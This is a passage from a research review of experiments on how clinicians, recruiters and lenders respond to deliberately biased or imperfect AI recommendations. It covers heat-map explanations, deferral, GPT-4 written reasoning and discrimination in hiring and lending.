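| 3 | 1 in 8 | 91% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1 in 3 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 in 4 | 55% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The scores did not make people delegate more often, but they helped people choose better systems when they did delegate. Participants learned after every question whether the answer was right, but those who saw only names still misjudged how common the bad systems were, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time.

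Full information helped much more. When nine of the ten systems were bad, participants who saw both ratings got about three more answers right per ten questions than those who saw only names. They still delegated only 58% of the questions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had delegated everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons for not delegating more.

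Participants rated a system's overall quality, not its errors by group, so the experiment did not test whether people notice unfairness. They were also given a verdict on the data, "high" or "low", whereas participants in the face experiments got the raw material and had to judge it themselves. This may explain much of the difference in how well the two disclosures worked, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

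### Data sources or error rates

Whether a disclosure is useful depends on what decisions its reader can make. In the earlier example, a diagnostic tool misses 10% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. If 10% of the patients in each group have the disease, and the tool correctly clears 90% of those who don't, then out of 1,000 patients in group A it will clear 810 healthy people and 10 who are ill. A patient it clears therefore has a 1.2% chance of having the disease. In group B it will clear 810 healthy people and 20 who are ill, so the chance is 2.4%. A doctor who knows this might reasonably order another test for a cleared patient in group B.

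The doctor could not learn any of this from a list of data sources. Knowing that the records came from four city hospitals, for example, would not show whether the tool misses more cases in group B, or how many more. The same list could help the people who buy the tool. If it showed that the data included few patients like their own, they could ask for a local test or refuse to buy. An explanation of a single output, such as a highlighted part of a scan, describes how the system handled one patient, not how often it fails.

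The experiments give some support for showing people error rates. The four faces in Chen and Sundar's study in effect showed error rates by race, with no errors on the two white faces and errors on both Black faces. Participants responded to this, whereas most of those who saw skewed training images in the later experiments did not suspect anything.

However, reliable error rates are hard to produce. If a developer has only 50 confirmed cases from group B and the tool misses 10 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Patients also belong to several groups at once, and there may be hardly any test cases for, say, older Black women with kidney disease. The developer's rates may not hold at a particular hospital either, as happened with the revised Epic sepsis model. A hospital could calculate its own rates, though not all hospitals check their tools for bias.

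Researchers could test the value of these rates by giving them to some doctors and not others, then counting the missed cases in each group of patients. Doctors might not use the rates well. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants with full information still answered two-fifths of the questions themselves, even though they could use a much more accurate system with one click.

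## Clinicians given a deliberately biased diagnostic model

A doctor who knows nothing about a model's training data might still catch its mistakes if the software showed the basis for each prediction. The FDA has encouraged this by asking developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the idea in a randomized trial, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 2023. They built models with a known bias, gave the predictions to clinicians, and showed half the clinicians an explanation that exposed the bias.

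### Three models with a known fault

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read short case descriptions, called vignettes, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that narrows the airways. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

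According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine vignettes had no AI, the next six had it, and the last had the opinion of an imaginary colleague. The AI scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. In three of the six AI vignettes, all the scores came from a standard model. In the other three, a biased model supplied one score and the standard model supplied the other two. Participants did not know which kind of model they were seeing.

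The trial's registry record, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three biased models. One gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or older. Another gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Old age makes pneumonia more likely and obesity makes heart failure more likely, so many of these scores would not have looked absurd. The filter resembles the kind of distribution shift a new scanner could cause.

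The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray, and they appeared only when a score was above 50. The software calculates how strongly each visual feature raised the score, then colours the parts of the image where the influential features are. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two examples. The standard model highlighted the lung of a patient with pneumonia. The biased pneumonia model, which the researchers had trained to estimate age, highlighted bones, because bone density falls as people get older.

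Without AI, participants made the right judgment 73.0% of the time.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but this difference was not significant. The true effect could plausibly range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps may recover some of the lost accuracy, but they clearly did not restore it to its level without AI. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as expected from models that erred only by giving high scores.

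These results also show how a hospital could overlook the problem. If the model were biased for 15% of a hospital's patients and the trial's figures applied there, accuracy without heat maps would fall by 11.3 points for those patients and rise by 2.9 points for the rest, for an overall gain of about 0.8 points. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the model was helping. Overall accuracy would fall only if the model were biased for more than about a fifth of patients.

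### Why the heat maps did not help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the biased predictions. In the university's account, Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand both what a heat map is for and what a particular one means. For instance, someone who took the coloured patch for the site of the disease would have misread it.

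Even a clinician who understands heat maps has to look at the map, notice that the highlighted area has nothing to do with pneumonia, conclude that the score is worthless, and then make the diagnosis without it. The last step may be hard, since participants were wrong about a quarter of the time without AI, so many of them probably had no firm opinion to fall back on. The trial's accuracy figures don't show which step people failed at, and the remedy depends on that. Training could help people who misread the maps, but it would do less for those who saw the problem and could not think of a better answer.

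A heat map also shows only where the influential features are. If a model highlights the lower left lung, the clinician cannot tell whether the model detected an infection there or an irrelevant mark on the image. The biased pneumonia model was an easy case because the bones are outside the lungs.

Heat maps may add little even when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the AI and 87.7% with its prediction. Adding a heat map raised this to 88.5%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

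### What vignettes leave out

Clinicians could perform better or worse on a ward than in a web survey. On a ward they can examine the patient, order another test or see whether antibiotics work. They are also responsible for a real person, which might make them more careful. But they are busier, and a tool that has been right for months may have made them less watchful. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34.

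Half of the AI vignettes included biased scores, which is probably a much higher share than in a tool that a hospital has chosen to buy. But each participant saw only three biased scores, too few to discover a pattern by comparing cases. The trial therefore tested whether clinicians could correct individual cases with the help of an explanation. It could not show whether they would become suspicious after a year of use, or how many patients would be harmed if they did not.

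### Hiding the predictions that are wrong

If clinicians cannot reject a wrong prediction, the software could withhold it. Challen and colleagues recommended in 2019 that systems make no prediction when their confidence is low. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this on 259 clinicians, again with vignettes of acute respiratory failure. When a score was hidden, participants read instead that the model "defers to you", and had to tick a box confirming that this did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

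The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which is better than any real system could do. In cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time with no AI, 50% when they saw its prediction, and 55% when the software hid it. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

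However, the mix of errors had changed. Clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment without AI, 41% when they saw wrong predictions, and 42% when the software hid those predictions. Hiding them reversed only the increase in unnecessary treatment, which went from 40% without AI to 55% with wrong predictions and back to 41%. This pattern is worrying because withholding antibiotics from someone with pneumonia can do more harm than giving them to someone without it.

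Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, despite ticking the box, or that the diagnoses that still had scores may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools might therefore solve the problem, but the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to separate these influences.

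The result casts some doubt on studies that simulate the benefits of deferral. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) found that having an AI read chest X-rays first and pass the uncertain ones to physicians would beat either alone at diagnosing a severe form of lung failure. Simulations usually combine answers that people and software gave separately. They assume that a doctor who receives a case from the AI will read it as if there were no AI, but the clinicians in the 2025 experiment did not.

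### Reasons in words instead of heat maps

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which doctors may find easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short description of the patient. One group worked alone. The others saw output from OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

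| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (percentage points) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

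Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. The last column supports this only in the comparison between reasoning and the list of five. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong ones about as often as those who could also read the reasoning. Participants typed in their own answers, so those who rejected a wrong diagnosis could still replace it with another wrong one.

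Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning over a bare answer may have arisen because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned this way, and because radiologists were somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which every format was equally right or wrong, though this also removed cases where the format might have mattered. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the radiologists in this experiment would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

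The results for lists are clearer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on the list. One might have expected a list to make doctors more critical, since they often write down several possible diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early.

Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis rejected most of GPT-4's errors, whereas clinicians in the Michigan trial were easily misled. One possible reason is that a radiologist can check a written claim, such as that a lesion contains fluid, against the scan, while a heat map contains no such claim. But radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when no reasons were given, so written reasoning can't fully explain the difference. The radiologists were also specialists reading scans, and researchers had not built GPT-4's errors in for a particular group of patients,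 as they had in the Michigan trial. Trials that gave doctors deliberately wrong chatbot advice are closer to the Michigan design.

Another weakness of written reasons is that they do not necessarily describe how the language model reached its answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. The Michigan heat maps, by contrast, came from a calculation inside the model and correctly showed that it was using the bones. A language model that diagnosed pneumonia because the patient was 85 could write a convincing paragraph about the lungs and never mention age, which would make the bias harder to detect. To find out how often this happens, researchers could give a language model the same age bias, show clinicians its written reasons, and count the wrong diagnoses in older and younger patients.

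### Physicians who saw whether their patients recovered

Clinicians who cannot judge a prediction when they receive it might still learn from what happens to the patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered, which is much better feedback than physicians would get on a ward. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

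| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

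In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients with the less favourable label. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most patients with the more favourable label and came to believe that it worked. General internet users had made the same mistakes in an earlier study by the same team, so medical training did not seem to protect against them.

The evidence was easy to misread. A physician who treated patients at the average rates in the first experiment would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others. The AI therefore seemed to be right, but the difference arose entirely because the physician gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. To discover this, the physician had to compare only the patients who had received the drug, who recovered at about the same rate in both groups (about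 19 of 27 and 12 of 17). Challen and colleagues give a similar example, in which cancer patients do badly because a poor prognosis led to palliative care.

In the second experiment, physicians had to compare patients who got the drug with those who did not. The average participant treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. But people naturally credit a treatment when a patient gets better after receiving it.

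Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more often than the others did, so a hospital could not assume that its more sceptical staff would catch the error.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensible to follow the labels. The physicians had no knowledge of the disease, no patient histories and no warning that the classification might be untested, and doctors usually have good reason to follow an established protocol instead of their impressions of a few dozen patients. But Vinas and colleagues argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they saw. This criticism seems right for the second experiment, where the average ratings were far from zero for both groups. In the first, the physicians' rating for "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly correct, but they overrated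 the drug for the other patients.

### Radiologists and a model that was better than most of them

The clinicians in these experiments gave wrong predictions too much weight, but people can also underweight good ones. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. By that standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the participants.

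Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to them, but on average did not make the radiologists more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced radiologists' errors by 4%. The radiologists had something to add to the AI's predictions, since the best possible combination of the two would have had an AUC of 0.88.

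Extra information cannot make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average. To work out where radiologists departed from perfect reasoning, Agarwal and colleagues used this formula:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given AI prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A perfect reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and calculates the ratio only among patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, so b was smaller than d. They also wrongly treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

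For example, suppose that 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts one patient's chance at 60%, while the AI puts it at 40%. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as independent, it counts as evidence of disease, because 40% is twice the average. The likelihood ratio is (0.4/0.6) / (0.2/0.8), or about 2.7, which raises the radiologist's estimate from 60% to 80%. But the AI's estimate is based partly on the same shadow. If the AI usually gives 70% to X-rays like this one, then 40% is evidence against disease, and the radiologist's estimate should go down. Giving the AI half its proper weight (b = 0.5) reduces the error, but the estimate still rises to 71%.

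Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could not by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse than having no AI; it only loses some of the AI's benefit. Radiologists who treat the prediction as independent of their own information can make worse decisions than they would without it, and this could easily happen when the prediction is uncertain.

These findings are compatible with the Michigan trial. If clinicians give every prediction moderate weight because they can't tell good ones from bad ones, they will rely too little on a model that is usually better than they are and too much on one that researchers have deliberately biased. Telling them to trust AI more, or less, would correct one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

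Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own readings correctly, most patients should have their X-rays read either by a radiologist alone or by the AI alone. Participants had already received written instructions, a video and 50 example cases showing the AI's output, so a short introduction to a tool does not seem to be enough, though longer training with feedback might be. If radiologists did combine the two correctly, it would make sense to give many more of them the AI's predictions.

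### How a Swedish trial divided the reading of mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which the number of radiologists depended on a risk score from 1 to 10, assigned by software. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

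Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to ecancer (2026), interim results had shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. Reading every mammogram once instead of twice would cut the workload by half, so only a small minority can have needed a second reader.

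For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, radiologists found about 74 at screening, and the other 26 appeared before the next screening (interval cancers). A 12% reduction would leave about 23 interval cancers in the AI group, so radiologists there must have found about 95 cancers at screening to reach 80.5% sensitivity. That is about 21 more cancers found at screening, but only about three fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 18 or so would probably have turned up at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused trouble.

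The trial is still much stronger evidence than a vignette study, because it involved real patients and followed them until cancers appeared. It also compared two complete ways of working, which is the choice a hospital faces, but this means it does not show that radiologists caught the software's mistakes. The improvement could have come from the marks on the images, the second reading of high-risk mammograms, or radiologists looking harder when they knew a score was high.

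Dividing the work by risk score also lets bias do harm in a new way. If the software gave low scores to cancers in one group of women, most of those women would have one reader instead of the two they would have had without AI, and that reader would see a reassuring score. Like the hospital in the earlier example, a screening programme could improve overall while becoming worse for that group. The programme could check for this by comparing interval cancers between groups.

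## Recruiters and lenders given discriminatory recommendations

Recruiters and lenders have few chances to discover bias from outcomes, so they have to notice it in the recommendations. When a doctor follows a biased model and misdiagnoses a patient, the failed treatment can reveal the mistake. Hiring outcomes rarely reveal mistakes this way. If a recruiter interviews one good candidate instead of another, the employer still gets a good candidate, and nobody sees how the other would have done. Lenders learn whether the people they lent to repaid, but not whether the people they refused would have.

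Many employers assume that people can detect and correct AI bias. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

### Picking three of five candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs with the help of biased recommendations. The researchers recruited members of the US public online and paid them $8.65 for about 25 minutes. The participants were not professional recruiters, and they most commonly reported having a little hiring experience.

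Each participant chose candidates for four jobs, drawn from 16 occupations ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Each job had five male candidates. Two were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was plainly unqualified. Names and membership of student and cultural associations indicated race. The four serious candidates were about equally qualified, because the researchers used work histories that had received similar ratings from 40 people in a separate test. Participants had four minutes to pick three men to interview.

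Participants did the first task without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models favoured white candidates, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, they recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Participants believed the study was about efficiency and whether AI and people make similar choices.

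In 15% of tasks, participants picked the unqualified man, which suggests that some were hardly reading. Wilson and colleagues discarded those tasks and others in which an error had affected the recommendations, leaving 1,526. The table shows the results for the well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
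| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men and leave one out. When the AI severely favoured white candidates, they left out a non-white man 90% of the time. White candidates then had a 95% chance of an interview and non-white candidates 55%, compared with about 75% for each group without AI.

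The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI and could sensibly use its recommendation to break the tie. Each participant also saw only one severely biased recommendation, which was poor evidence of bias because an unbiased system picking two of the four candidates at random would pick two of the same race one time in three. The experiment therefore does not show that people would follow an AI in rejecting a clearly better candidate. But near-ties are probably common in real hiring, and a bias that settles all of them in the same direction could exclude many people.

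Some evidence suggests that participants resisted bias when they recognised it. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias that matched a familiar stereotype, with white men recommended for well-paid jobs and non-white men for badly paid ones, changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average. When the bias ran against the stereotype, it changed their choices by 49 points. This result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that people look for the kinds of discrimination they have heard of and miss others.

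Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, such as "white" with "high status", on the theory that faster sorting reveals a stronger mental link. Those who took it first made choices that went against stereotype about 13% more often, for instance by picking Black candidates for well-paid jobs. The University of Washington suggests that employers might reduce bias by including such tests in training, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Although the overall pattern was statistically significant, no comparison between individual groups was. The pattern also combined tasks with and without AI, so it does not show that the test made people more resistant to the AI in particular. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices,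 and a simple reminder about stereotypes might have worked as well.

### Professionals warned that an AI could make them discriminate

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied whether human oversight, which EU law requires for high-risk AI, prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They published a fuller account in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

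The applicants were more than 500 members of the public with money at stake. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much they would give back if someone lent them 100 points that they could turn into 300. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at the sums and who would repay the most. A "fair" AI used applicants' age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, which the researchers called an interview score. A discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

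Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked without AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the discriminatory one. The screen showed a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade, so users of the discriminatory AI could see its bias. In one example, a man got two pluses for being male and a woman got two minuses for being female. The researchers had also told these users that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and had told users of the fair AI that relying on it would not. They screened out people who failed questions about the instructions, roughly a third of those who started.

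HR professionals earned 4 points for each sum that an applicant they hired got right, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers earned whatever one of their borrowers gave back. At €4.30 per 100 points, HR professionals made €6.00 on average and bankers €4.40. Applicants nobody chose got only a fee for taking part.

Gaudeul and colleagues had expected the professionals to follow the fair AI more often than the discriminatory one, but the professionals followed both equally, and not very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

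The recommendations still affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and Germans. The professionals often disagreed with the AI, but their disagreements did not target its bias, so their oversight did not cancel that bias.

Their own preferences mattered too. Before they saw any applicants, only 17% said gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% said nationality was. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

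This raises the worry that even a fair AI could help a prejudiced employer discriminate more precisely by providing better information. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer will hire the woman only if she is better by at least 2. With accurate AI estimates, the employer hires the man. Without them, the employer might misjudge the two as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it. The professionals' preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one.

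### Whether the discriminatory AI was worth following

Gender and nationality helped predict how these applicants would perform. In hiring, the discriminatory model was 91.3% accurate and the fair one 84.5%, though both figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. Someone who cared only about money had a reason to follow the discriminatory AI. The table shows how much the professionals lost on average by making their own choices.

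| | Result of applicants they chose | Result of applicants the AI recommended | Earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, discriminatory AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums | €0.84 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums | €0.22 |
| Lending, discriminatory AI | 109.8 points | 119.8 points | €0.43 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points | 114.9 points | €0.33 |

However, greed does not explain the results well. If the professionals had knowingly traded fairness for money, they would have followed the discriminatory AI more than the fair one. They may not have realised that the discriminatory AI was more accurate, since they got no feedback and rated the two AIs as equally accurate.

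They also rated them as equally fair, which is harder to explain. Some may have thought it fair to use any information that predicts performance. Others may have forgotten the warning by the time they answered. The experiment had no group that used the discriminatory AI without a warning, so the warning may still have made people follow this AI somewhat less than they otherwise would have.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and asked them to think aloud as they repeated part of the task. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. But they saw their job as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Their answers suggest that some reviewers would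 leave a bias uncorrected if they thought the company wanted it, though 13 volunteers may not be representative of all 1,411 people.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI. These measures would help people detect bias, but would do less when a reviewer knows about a bias and thinks correcting it is someone else's job.

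### Not noticing and not wanting to know

Participants in the American experiment may not have noticed the bias, whereas the European professionals had been told about it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) gives clearer evidence that people can fail to notice bias. Participants chose one job candidate from each of 20 pairs, with advice from an AI. Fourteen pairs consisted of a man and a woman with broadly similar qualifications, and the AI recommended the same gender in all 14. An unbiased system would do this about once in 8,000 attempts. Photographs showed each candidate's gender, so participants had enough evidence to detect the bias.

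Of the 294 participants whose answers passed the quality checks, only eight reported any systematic bias. Many had tried to work out how the AI made its choices, and suggested that it gave extra weight to education or soft skills, or that it preferred the candidate on the left. The question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed anything about the tool, so a few more may have suspected bias without mentioning it. Even so, the result suggests that seeing many cases is not enough for users to detect a pattern, because they also have to think of comparing the right groups.

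Other people may prefer not to find out. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private US lender. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, the AI predicted that one borrower had less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation or override it and approve both loans, and they could see an explanation of the prediction before deciding.

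Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan calls this willful ignorance. A loan officer who doesn't know why the AI rejected a borrower can follow its advice, collect the bonus and keep a clear conscience. The avoidance faded when the explanations were described as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which is consistent with people avoiding bad news about discrimination.

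Some of the avoidance may have had a more innocent cause. In a further experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have helped them make more accurate decisions, because they did not think through how they would use each possible explanation.

The Joint Research Centre's interface displayed the explanation so that nobody could avoid it, but users still let the discriminatory AI influence them. The results may differ from Chan's because the participants faced different choices. Chan's participants could help a borrower the AI had penalised without taking a loan away from anyone else. The European professionals had to reject one applicant to accept the other, and gender was only one of six graded characteristics on the screen. Someone who objected to the minuses for being female still had to decide whether the woman was better overall.

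In these experiments, most people did not spot even an extreme gender bias when nobody had mentioned it. Telling people about a bias did not reliably lead them to correct for it, and financial incentives gave them a reason not to look. An employer that trains its recruiters to recognise bias therefore also needs to make sure they do not lose out by acting on what they find.

### Warnings, and biases that people keep

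A general reminder that AI makes mistakes is easier to provide than an explanation of every recommendation. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such reminders in three experiments on an invented medical task. Participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, first 60 with an AI's help and then 25 alone. The AI's errors all went in the same direction.

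In the first experiment, participants read either that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising the errors made people less likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this carry-over. But in the third, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who never had its help.

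This was a favourable setting for a warning because anyone who doubted the AI could check the answer by looking at the cells. A recruiter who doubts a recommendation can't check it this way, which may be why the Joint Research Centre's more specific warning did not lead professionals to follow the discriminatory AI any less than the fair one.

Kuhl and Bush tested whether an AI's bias continues to affect people's hiring choices after they stop using it. Participants judged 20 pairs of candidates before using the AI and another 20 afterwards. To separate bias from merit, the researchers analysed only pairs with equal total scores, which left 130 participants. Those who had seen recommendations alone shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured. Recruiters might therefore keep making similar choices after their employer withdraws a biased tool.

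Participants who had also seen explanations shifted the other way, towards the gender that the AI had disfavoured. Each explanation was that the losing candidate would have won with a higher score in a particular area, such as education. This was untrue for the mixed pairs, because gender had decided all of them. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people react against the AI's preferences, perhaps without realising it. While using the AI, however, these participants had followed it about as often as the others. A recruiter who favours women because an AI favoured men is still biased. Each group also had only 30 to 40 people, so it would be unwise to design a hiring tool around this result.

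### Danish recruiters who made an AI's lists fairer

Evidence from actual recruiting is more encouraging. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them 100 recommended candidates for each job, and they can use or skip these recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

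They divided the proportion of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same proportion for men. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to hear about a job. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
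| People contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People found by searching after looking at the AI's list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the AI's list | 0.85 |

By the same measure, severe bias towards white candidates produced a ratio of about 0.58 in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produced the fairest lists. This is the least certain of their findings, because recruiters decided when to use the AI, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. They may have used it more for jobs where it was easier to find women. Comparing the candidates recruiters contacted from the AI's lists with the full lists avoids this problem. For the jobs where recruiters used them, the full lists had a ratio of 0.66, which is about what recruiters would have reached by picking names at random, but the candidates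 they contacted had a ratio of 0.79.

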